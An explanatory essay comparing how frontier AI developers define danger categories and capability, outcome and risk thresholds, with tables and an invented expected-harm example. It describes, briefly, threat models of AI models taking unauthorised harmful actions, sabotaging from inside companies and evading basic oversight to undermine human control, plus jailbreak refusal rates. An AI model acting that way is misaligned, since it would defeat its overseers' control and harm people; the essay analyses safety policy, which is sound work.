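# Are danger categories for frontier AI models fixed, or do they depend on context?

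## What does it mean to put an AI model in a danger category?

AI developers and lawmakers sort the most capable AI models into danger categories, which are for models that could cause severe harm, or help people cause it, and therefore need particular safeguards. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, put its model GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the higher of its two categories and one it had never used before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra that same month but reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. It judged that its safeguards made the model safe enough for everyone else.

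The company held that Astra belongs in its most dangerous category and also that it could be released to the public. These claims are compatible because the category describes what Astra can do, while the release decision depends on what people can get from it with the safeguards working. Some of the disagreement over whether danger categories are "fixed" or "depend on context" comes from confusing the category with the release decision.

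### From test to release decision

Strictly speaking, a model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. People use it as part of a system that also includes a scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts), filters, account checks and monitoring. The same weights can power a plain chat window or an agent that writes and executes code for hours. Classifying a model also requires a rule for which versions count as the same model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts different versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, and Google tests a later version again if it has gained meaningful new abilities.

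The deployment context is everything about a particular use that affects the risk of harm: who can use the model, with which tools and permissions, under which safeguards, and whether the weights are public. Public weights matter a great deal because anyone who has them may be able to remove the safeguards. Context also includes how the model is used before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research inside sealed-off computers, practical use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's own trained restraint as access widens.

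Every danger category is based on a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm with an AI model, and by what steps. OpenAI used two threat models for Astra. In the first, a malicious user gets the model to break into a hardened system. In the second, the model takes harmful actions that nobody authorised, without a malicious user's involvement. This can happen inside the company, so limits on customers do not prevent it.

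Google sets out the path from test to release in the most detail. Its staff start with threat models and work out the smallest set of abilities that each harm would require. They then test the model for those abilities, using scaffolding and extra computing time because a system that someone later builds with the model may be more capable than the model alone. If the model reaches a defined level, it enters the category. Google calls the risk assessed up to this point "inherent risk", meaning the risk if nobody did anything to reduce it.

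The company next applies safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights against theft and tampering, and deployment measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse and verifying users. Staff then test the safeguards and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For the more serious levels, they also write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable, which others can assess. Finally, a governance body inside the company decides whether to release the model.

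A more dangerous model can be harder to misuse on any one attempt, as OpenAI's figures for Astra show. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, but it also refused more of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model past its restrictions), 91.5% compared with Sol's 59%. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a determined attacker can try repeatedly, so a refusal rate can only be part of the case for release. OpenAI also uses classifiers that screen for abuse and more closely monitors accounts that it considers risky.

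### The main schemes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies models separately in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in an area if it would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it would open an unprecedented one. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, whether or not the company plans to release anything. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened this standard.

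Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began in September 2023 with AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a ladder on which greater ability calls for stricter protection. It rewrote the scheme in February 2026. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with the argument for safety that any developer at that point ought to be able to make. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 is about help with weapons of known kinds, and CB-2 about help in developing new ones. (ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of changes in company documents, links the second label to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.)

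Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way if nobody took countermeasures. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

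Other companies have their own schemes. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Most of these schemes rate a model separately for each kind of harm. Astra's Critical rating, for example, covers cybersecurity and not biology.

### Definition, placing and consequences

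Putting a model in a danger category involves a definition, a judgement and consequences. The definition is the published description of what puts a model in the category. Someone judges that a particular model fits that description, and the developer then has to do certain things or refrain from them. "Danger categories are fixed" could be a claim about any of these three parts. Each can stay constant or vary, either over time or between deployments of one model at the same time.

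A danger category normally has the same definition for every deployment, but that definition can refer to how a model is used, so the same model can fall inside the category in one use and outside it in another. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if sabotage by such a system could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. A model might meet that description when it helps to train its successor inside an AI company, but it would not when it answers a shop's customer emails. Definitions also change over time. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better.

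A model can move to a different category without any change to the model or the category's definition, if better tests reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. The safeguards required for a category vary the most. Since October 2024, Anthropic has called for intensive adversarial testing before it offers a model under its ASL-3 standard to the general public, but for its own staff and sufficiently trusted users it calls for access controls and monitoring instead. Google may wait until a model reaches a level before choosing specific measures, so that they suit the threats at that time. Anthropic has stopped listing required controls for future capability levels because it found such lists "overly rigid".

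The meaning of a category label can change. Anthropic at first used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 it restricted the term to safeguards. Under that usage, someone who calls Claude "an ASL-3 model" is describing the protection around the model. Two people could easily agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether "the ASL" depends on context, because one means the category a model is placed in and the other means the safeguards that follow from that placement.

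Astra's case comes apart along the same lines.

| | Between deployments | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition of Critical** | One definition for all users and settings | OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026 |
| **Placing of Astra** | One placing for the model as a whole | "Cannot rule out" Critical on 7 August; meets Critical on 1 September |
| **Consequences** | Advanced cyber work for selected testers only | Wider access for defenders to follow the first testers |

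OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the early assessment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the planned rewrite and adds that much of the framework dates back to 2023. The definition of Astra's category and Astra's placement in it were therefore the same across deployments, while the consequences of that placement depended on the deployment. All three were changing over time.

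OpenAI could have classified each deployment separately. It obtained its published benchmark results with the freer access that it grants to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and the ordinary product is more restricted. It might therefore have called the defenders' version Critical and the ordinary one something lower. But a refusal can fail and a thief can copy the weights, and either would make the model's full ability available despite the restrictions. Classifying the model takes that risk into account, whereas classifying each deployment gives customers a better idea of what their product is likely to do.

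### What each side wants

One argument for fixed thresholds is that they let a company commit to safeguards in advance. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that passes a certain level of ability must have stricter safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, still framed this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. Such a commitment is most valuable when the company makes it early, before anyone knows whose launch it will delay. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of AI developers, also gives a practical reason to set thresholds beforehand: defences against biological or cyber harm may need long preparation, and without such thresholds, decisions about safety may become ad hoc.

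Fixed thresholds also let outsiders check how a developer has classified a model. If the criteria are published in advance, a critic who has the test results can argue that the model is in the wrong category. This is much harder if the developer publishes the criteria together with its verdict. People also hope that fixed thresholds will make companies easier to compare, but so far they have only partly done so, because a threshold that stays fixed at one company may not match the threshold of the same name at another. "Critical" is the higher of two levels at OpenAI and the highest of four at Microsoft, while Google uses the word for its main thresholds generally.

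People who favour danger categories that depend on context care most about tracking actual harm, which a model's ability indicates only indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum supports thresholds but concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after release. Google reasons that a small private deployment may carry far less risk than a public one, and that a new model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available with weaker protection. Anthropic now considers the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

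A drawback of flexibility is that it relies on subjective judgement, as its advocates acknowledge. Anthropic grants that when a policy requires a strong argument instead of a list of controls, companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Google says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The person making these judgements usually works for the company that wants to release the model, which is the situation where an advance commitment would have been most useful.

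The two positions overlap more than the words "fixed" and "relative" suggest. Someone who wants constant definitions and a single category for each model can still accept that vetted testers and the general public get different versions. Someone who thinks context matters can also agree that the rules for considering it should be published in advance. The positions conflict when context can decide whether the developer has to act at all. In Google's scheme, the company considers the scope of a deployment and the state of rival models when it assesses residual risk, after the model already has its category, and these factors can count in favour of release. An outsider may then know exactly where the threshold is, and agree that a model has crossed it, but be unable to predict what the company will do.

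## Should the line be drawn on computing power, capability, outcome or risk?

Developers and lawmakers can draw the line for a danger category on four main quantities. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Capability is what the model can do when tested. For an outcome threshold, a developer names a catastrophe and works out whether the model could enable someone to cause it. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk is the most direct measure of what everyone wants to prevent, but the closer a quantity is to harm, the later a developer learns its value and the less certain that value is.

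| | How to measure it | When a developer can know it | Distance from harm | Context it takes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Count the operations used in training | Before training, from the plan | Farthest: a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk | None |
| **Capability** | Set the model tasks, with tools and skilled prompting | After testing | Closer, but leaves out attackers and defences | The tools and help that testers provide |
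| **Outcome** | Trace routes to a named catastrophe and test for the abilities they require | After testing, once there is a plan for deployment | Close, but without a probability | Types of attacker, existing barriers, planned deployment |
| **Risk** | Estimate how likely the harm is and how large | Roughly before release, better as incidents accumulate | None | In principle, everything that affects harm |

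### Computing power as an early filter

Compute has the advantage that a company can forecast it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepts compute as a proxy for risk but calls it a very imperfect one. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but both relationships are only approximate.

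Computing power becomes a weaker guide to capability as training methods improve. Meta claims that the methods behind its Muse Spark model can match the abilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, a compute threshold set just low enough to include Maverick would miss a newer model of equal ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that compute thresholds can also include large but harmless models, which take up evaluators' time.

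A model's compute is also the same whether it is kept inside a laboratory or anyone can download its weights. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute to choose which models need closer examination and early precautions such as better security, but never to decide whether a model may be released. The European Union's AI Act mostly follows this approach, since it imposes extra duties on developers of models above its compute threshold but does not ban the models.

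OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different early measure, perplexity, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) on average, and a lower score is better. It measures the result of training rather than the computation used, so it should reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations would miss. However, an average over many kinds of text cannot show whether a model is unusually good at virology, and the score stays the same when someone gives the model better tools. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements. He wants developers to agree on limits and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

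### What a capability threshold leaves out

Most developers draw their lines on capability. Capability matters for risk because many abilities have both good and bad uses. A model that helps chemists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. But the harm also depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model cannot access it.

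Capability thresholds can also be less exact than they sound. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that companies word them too loosely. For instance, observers could reasonably disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in OpenAI's original framework. Some critics want numerical risk limits instead. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, would rather have standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one. Such a list would make it easier to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the abilities on it would be even further removed from harm.

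### Meta's outcome thresholds

Meta (2025) based its first safety framework on outcomes. It started with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, identified "threat scenarios" that could lead to them, and then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. Meta argued that outcomes make more durable thresholds than capabilities, because technology changes faster than the outcomes people want to avoid. It also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it had a particular ability. Expert knowledge of biology, for example, would not make a model Critical if the other barriers to making a weapon remained.

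"Uniquely enable" is a demanding test. If a model raises a group's chance of completing an attack from 5% to 50%, it has not, strictly speaking, uniquely enabled the attack, because the group could have succeeded without it. Meta partly addressed such cases through its lower High category, which covered models that gave "significant uplift" without enabling a whole scenario.

Meta has since changed the test. It announced a new version in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and has used it for both Muse Spark and the later Muse Spark 1.1. Under this version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and Critical if continuing to develop it could do so. "Uniquely enable" remains only as another way for a model to become Critical, when the risk from deploying it cannot be reduced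 enough.

Meta also changed the heading for the Critical category from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than the headings suggest, because Meta could already resume development under the old version once it had found adequate safeguards. More importantly, a model can now enter the main categories by making a catastrophe substantially easier, even if the catastrophe was already possible.

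Meta's cybersecurity tests show how much an outcome threshold still relies on measuring capability. One of Meta's outcomes is the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Staff begin with simple hacking puzzles and give the model ten attempts at each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category of puzzle, they rate the model Moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any, they provisionally rate it High and hold back deployment while they run harder tests. Working code that exploits a critical flaw in widely used software, for example, would confirm the High rating.

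Meta therefore defines the category by outcome but uses a capability test to decide whether a model belongs in it. Someone still has to judge which score corresponds to a real chance of catastrophe. This approach improves on an ordinary capability threshold because the tests are based on a stated route to harm and take account of the planned deployment. For example, if Meta intends to publish the weights, it also tests what the model can do after others train it further.

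Choosing the outcomes also involves judgement. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the cyber outcomes in the 2025 version of Meta's framework as set very high. One was a fully automated break-in to an up-to-date company network that followed best security practice. The equivalent scenario in Meta's current framework involves security typical for the kind of system under attack, so a less capable model could meet it.

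### Expected harm: a worked example

The simplest risk threshold is a limit on the harm to expect from a model in a year:

**yearly expected harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success**

The subtraction removes the attacks that would have succeeded anyway. It gives the increase in percentage points, which matters because a relative increase can mislead. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

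All the numbers in this example are invented. Criminals who attack hospital computer systems succeed in 1% of attempts without the model and in 3% with its unrestricted help. Each success causes $200 million of damage. A regulator has limited the expected harm from any model to $100 million a year. A model crosses the developer's capability line if, in tests without safeguards, it raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. This model raises it by two points. The table includes only attempts by people who can get access to the model.

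| Deployment | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Over the capability line? | Over the risk limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers only | 1 | 3% | $4 million | Yes | No |
| Public, without safeguards | 100 | 3% | $400 million | Yes | Yes |
| Public, with safeguards | 100 | 1.2% | $40 million | Yes | No |
| Public weights, safeguards removed | 300 | 3% | $1,200 million | Yes | Yes |

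The model has the same capability throughout, so it is over the capability line in every case. Whether it is over the risk limit depends on who can use it and how well the safeguards work. The risk can also change after release. If someone publishes a way around the safeguards and the attackers' chance of success increases from 1.2% to 1.8%, expected harm rises from $40 million to $160 million, although the model is no more capable.

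The capability line is still useful because it takes into account that the weights could be stolen. The version for vetted testers looks safe, with an expected harm of $4 million, but that could rise to $1,200 million if a thief published the weights. A risk estimate would show this only if the developer remembered to include theft.

The formula's simplifications can also hide danger. It assumes that people make the same number of attempts with or without the model. If the unguarded public version attracted 20 extra attempts, there would be 3.6 expected successes instead of 1, and the expected harm would be $520 million instead of $400 million. An average also counts ten small disasters the same as one ten times as large. Regulators sometimes treat the large one as worse. Under a Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be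 a hundred times less likely.

### The case for risk limits, and the trouble with estimates

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk is the better measure in principle because it is what society cares about. A company that limits compute or capability may restrict a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one. Estimating risk also lets a company compare different kinds of harm. If it sets capability thresholds for biology and cybersecurity separately, it may unknowingly accept far more danger in one area than in the other. Estimates of expected deaths or financial losses can show the difference. Koessler and colleagues grant that a company could get this benefit from the estimates alone, without adopting a risk limit.

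Like any threshold set in advance, a risk limit makes it harder for a company to excuse whatever it finds. It also links the risk estimate to a decision, so staff can't simply ignore it. A regulator that sets a risk limit can let companies look for cheaper or more effective safeguards instead of prescribing particular ones that might soon be out of date.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. In the hospital example, suppose that the unguarded public model could lead to anything from 10 to 1,000 attempts a year. Expected harm would then be between $40 million and $4 billion, a range too wide to show whether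 it exceeds $100 million. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection, so they would let risk estimates inform a decision to release a model but not determine it.

Risk limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. The developer in the example could bring the unguarded release under the limit by assuming 20 attempts a year instead of 100, and no test of the model would disprove that assumption. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and that companies bring in outside assessors. Different assessors could also judge separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, without estimating the total risk. These measures would help, but they wouldn't remove the incentive, because a company that can't adjust a fixed limit has more reason to lower its estimate.

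Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers cannot foresee all the consequences or fairly be held responsible for them. The reply is that a regulator can specify which harms count. The case for holding the developer to a limit is strongest where a single event could do enormous damage and no other company stands between the developer and the user. However, a limit that covers only harm within twelve months would suit a company's planning cycle but might leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

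Finally, people disagree about how much risk is acceptable because they value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI differently. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a good argument for making the choice openly, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set it, because the public would bear the harm.

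### Using risk to set the capability line

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable. Staff would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and at what level of ability the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it when deciding what to do with a particular model.

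This is how the developer in the hospital example set its capability line. With 100 attempts a year and $200 million of damage per success, each percentage point added to the success rate adds $200 million a year in expected harm. A limit of $100 million therefore allows a gain of half a point. The developer still has to work out which test results correspond to a gain of that size, but it doesn't have to re-estimate the number of attackers for every new model.

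This kind of capability threshold still depends on uncertain assumptions about the outside world. If the developer had expected 1,000 attempts, it would have set the line at 0.05 percentage points, and with 10 attempts, at five points. The threshold becomes too strict or too lax when its assumptions stop being true. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing direct estimates of risk with the limit, in case the capability threshold was wrong or is out of date.

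They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too lax by its own estimates, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that the risk limit was meant to take away.

A line on capability also needs a matching standard for safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) finds that developers typically use one threshold to detect a dangerous ability and another to decide whether the model is safe enough to deploy with safeguards. Campos and colleagues (2025) pair "key risk indicators", which track the danger, with "key control indicators", which track how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches a set level, the matching control indicator must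 reach a level that keeps the risk within the agreed limit. In the hospital example, a gain of more than half a point without safeguards would require the developer to show that attackers who face the safeguards succeed no more than 1.5% of the time.

Meta's rules on biological weapons include an illustrative standard for controls on models above the Moderate level. Such a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known methods of getting around its restrictions. Meta may demand more for a more dangerous model or deployment. These rates are easy to check, but the remaining risk is much harder to estimate. If a model responded safely to 40% of attempts to get around its restrictions, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have only about a one in 10,000 chance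 of getting a safe response every time. Making a working weapon takes much more than one unsafe answer, so only an estimate of the remaining steps could show whether 40% is enough.

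## How do developers word their thresholds, and what context is already in the wording?

The developer in the hospital example could state its capability line as a number, half a percentage point. AI companies mostly state theirs in words, and the wording already includes a good deal of context. A company that draws its line at helping a novice make a known weapon has specified the user and the goal, and has assumed that the novice would probably fail alone. Some companies also specify the tools the model can use, how well the victims protect themselves and how much harm would follow.

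OpenAI's current wording is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a planned rewrite, but the company still classified Astra under version 2 two weeks later. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers, including tiers for manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic lists version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, as current. Google's latest version is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 in a note added to the announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

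### What makes a danger worth tracking

OpenAI first decides which areas of ability need thresholds. It tracks an area if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the harm. It must be measurable, so that tests can follow it closely. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new". Finally, the harm must be either immediate or inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

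An outcome is net new if people cannot currently cause it "as described" with existing tools and without frontier AI. The description includes the scale, the cost and the threat actor. Some governments have built biological weapons, so the weapons are not net new, but an attack by a lone biology student could be.

The criterion does not make clear which year's tools to compare with. OpenAI writes "currently" but then gives tools available in 2021 as an example. If ordinary laboratory equipment improved so much by 2030 that a student could make the weapon without AI, the outcome would still be net new compared with 2021 tools but not with 2030 tools. OpenAI could defend either answer.

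Areas that fail a criterion can become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. Help with nuclear and radiological weapons is one such category, though OpenAI says it would tighten safeguards there in consultation with the US government. Google's weapons thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. A model that was unusually good at nuclear weapons work could therefore reach a threshold at Google that has no equivalent at OpenAI.

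### Weapons: who gets help, and compared with what

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. "Counterfactual" means that help counts only if the novice would otherwise have lacked it, and OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This makes the threshold harder to reach, because if a model only saves a novice months of reading, OpenAI could say that a patient novice in 2021 would have succeeded anyway.

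Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of weapons, CB-1, sounds similar to OpenAI's. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. But Anthropic doesn't state a baseline here, so readers must decide what to compare the model's help against. The threshold also requires help with deployment, so a model that could guide someone through growing a pathogen, but not through spreading it, might meet OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

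Google describes the actor by resources instead of skill. A model reaches its critical threshold if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" in a set of reference scenarios and that help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A lower, tracked threshold has the same actors and scenarios but covers attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. The baseline for both is a world without generative AI. Because the critical threshold refers to expected harm, it depends on conditions outside the model nearly as much as a risk limit does.

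Companies also rank similar abilities differently. In the thresholds METR reproduces, Microsoft rates a model High if it meaningfully helps someone with a science education make a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's High level covers both cases.

OpenAI reserves Critical for greater dangers. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention treats as most serious. A model also reaches it if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete all the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. Under the second criterion, a model might reach Critical only once laboratories have automated enough of their equipment.

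CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, specifies the actor and baseline in more detail. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold if it could enable this team to take a new weapon from design to release, when the team would "otherwise" have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The potential harm must also be at least as great as that of COVID-19.

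But Anthropic also describes the specialists' expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to new weapons. If that expertise became common and materials were the main obstacle instead, a reader could argue that the threshold no longer applied to anything, regardless of the date in the footnote.

### Cyberattacks: how hard is hardened?

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend more on the target than on the attacker. OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems strengthened against attack) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws.

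There are again two ways for a model to reach Critical. The first is to use tools to find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits without human intervention. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The word "existing" in the High threshold means that a model's rating could depend on which models came before it. Suppose one model automates the slowest part of a cyberattack and attackers everywhere start using it. An equally capable model released a year later would not remove that bottleneck, because it would already be gone. A sensible assessor would probably rate both models High, but the wording allows a lower rating for the second. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem because it compares every model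 with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI's public summary of the Critical threshold refers to "many well-protected systems" and to work "without a person guiding each step". This wording is looser than the framework's because it allows a person to guide some of the steps and doesn't require the systems to be critical ones. The summary does not replace the framework's definition, but the two could lead to different verdicts on a model that needed occasional help.

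A model reaches Google's cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. The threshold doesn't specify an attacker, target or tools. Whether the uplift is sufficient depends on the harm, which in turn depends on the defences attackers meet, so better defences could bring an unchanged model back below the threshold. None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks.

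### AI research: companies measure against themselves

OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against its own researchers. A model counts as High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to "those researchers' 2024 baseline". The date fixes the comparison, except for researchers who joined after 2024, who have no 2024 baseline at OpenAI.

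The Critical level requires fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either from a superhuman research agent, or from making a generation's worth of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. It calls the faster progress a lagging indicator, since the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it.

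Anthropic also has two tests. Its models would cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold one (2 × 9).

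Anthropic compares progress both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the expected rate, since ninefold is two years of threefold progress (3 × 3) in one. But Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress would be no faster than before.

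For its automation threshold, Google asks whether a model can do all the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. A model that could do the research at four times the cost of people would meet Anthropic's replacement test but probably not Google's. If computing became cheaper, an unchanged model could cross either threshold.

### Thresholds that include use

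Google has another threshold for AI research, which a model reaches when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. Read literally, this threshold depends on what people have done with a model, so an unused model would stay below it however capable it was.

Anthropic acknowledges such cases by heading its list "Capability or usage threshold". Its threshold for sabotage by AI systems requires heavy reliance on the systems, access to sensitive assets, and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge.

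Google's nearest equivalent is a Tracked Capability Level defined by the model's abilities. A model reaches it when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough to evade "basic oversight mechanisms", that Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Whether a model reaches this level therefore depends on context, specifically how strong basic oversight is and what evidence is available.

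The table summarises the main thresholds. In the last column, "pinned" means that a date or a fixed record sets the basis for comparison, and "floats" means that this basis changes as the world changes.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Target or task | Tools | Severity | Pinned or floating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI biological and chemical, High** | Novice | Unlimited access to tools of 2021 | Create known threats | Not stated | OpenAI's general definition of severe harm | Pinned |
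| **OpenAI biological and chemical, Critical** | Expert, or the model alone | Not stated | Develop a new threat, or complete all the work on a biological one | Laboratory equipment, if the model works alone | Comparable to the most serious class of agent, for new threats | Floats |
| **OpenAI cyber, High** | Not stated | "Existing bottlenecks" | Reasonably hardened targets, or relevant flaws | Not stated | General definition | Floats |
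| **OpenAI cyber, Critical** | The model, with at most a goal from a person | Not stated | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | "Tool-augmented" for finding flaws | General definition | Floats |
| **OpenAI self-improvement, High** | OpenAI researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | AI research | Not stated | General definition | Pinned |
| **OpenAI self-improvement, Critical** | The model | Speed of progress in 2024 | Fully automated AI research | Not stated | General definition | Pinned for speed; "superhuman" floats |
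| **Anthropic CB-1** | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Make or obtain known weapons, and deploy them | Not stated | Catastrophic damage | Floats |
| **Anthropic CB-2** | Well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023 | New weapons, from design to release | Not stated | COVID-19 or worse | Pinned, except "currently" |
| **Anthropic sabotage** | The AI system | Not stated | High-stakes settings such as AI companies | Extensive access to sensitive assets | Substantially higher odds of global catastrophe | Floats |
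| **Anthropic automated research** | Anthropic's models | Its staff, or progress without much AI help | AI research | Not stated | Threats to security or the balance of power | Past progress pinned; staff and costs float |
| **Google weapons, critical level** | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Reference scenarios | Not stated | Severe | AI excluded; other tools float |
| **Google cyber** | Not stated | No generative AI | High-impact attacks | Not stated | Severe | AI excluded; defences float |
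| **Google stealth** | The model | Not stated | Basic oversight | Not stated | Significant loss of human control | Floats |
| **Google research acceleration** | Whoever uses the model | Historical rates | AI development | Not stated | Severe | Floats as the record grows |
| **Google research automation** | The model | Google's research teams and their costs | Improving AI capabilities | Not stated | Severe | Floats |

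### What a date holds still

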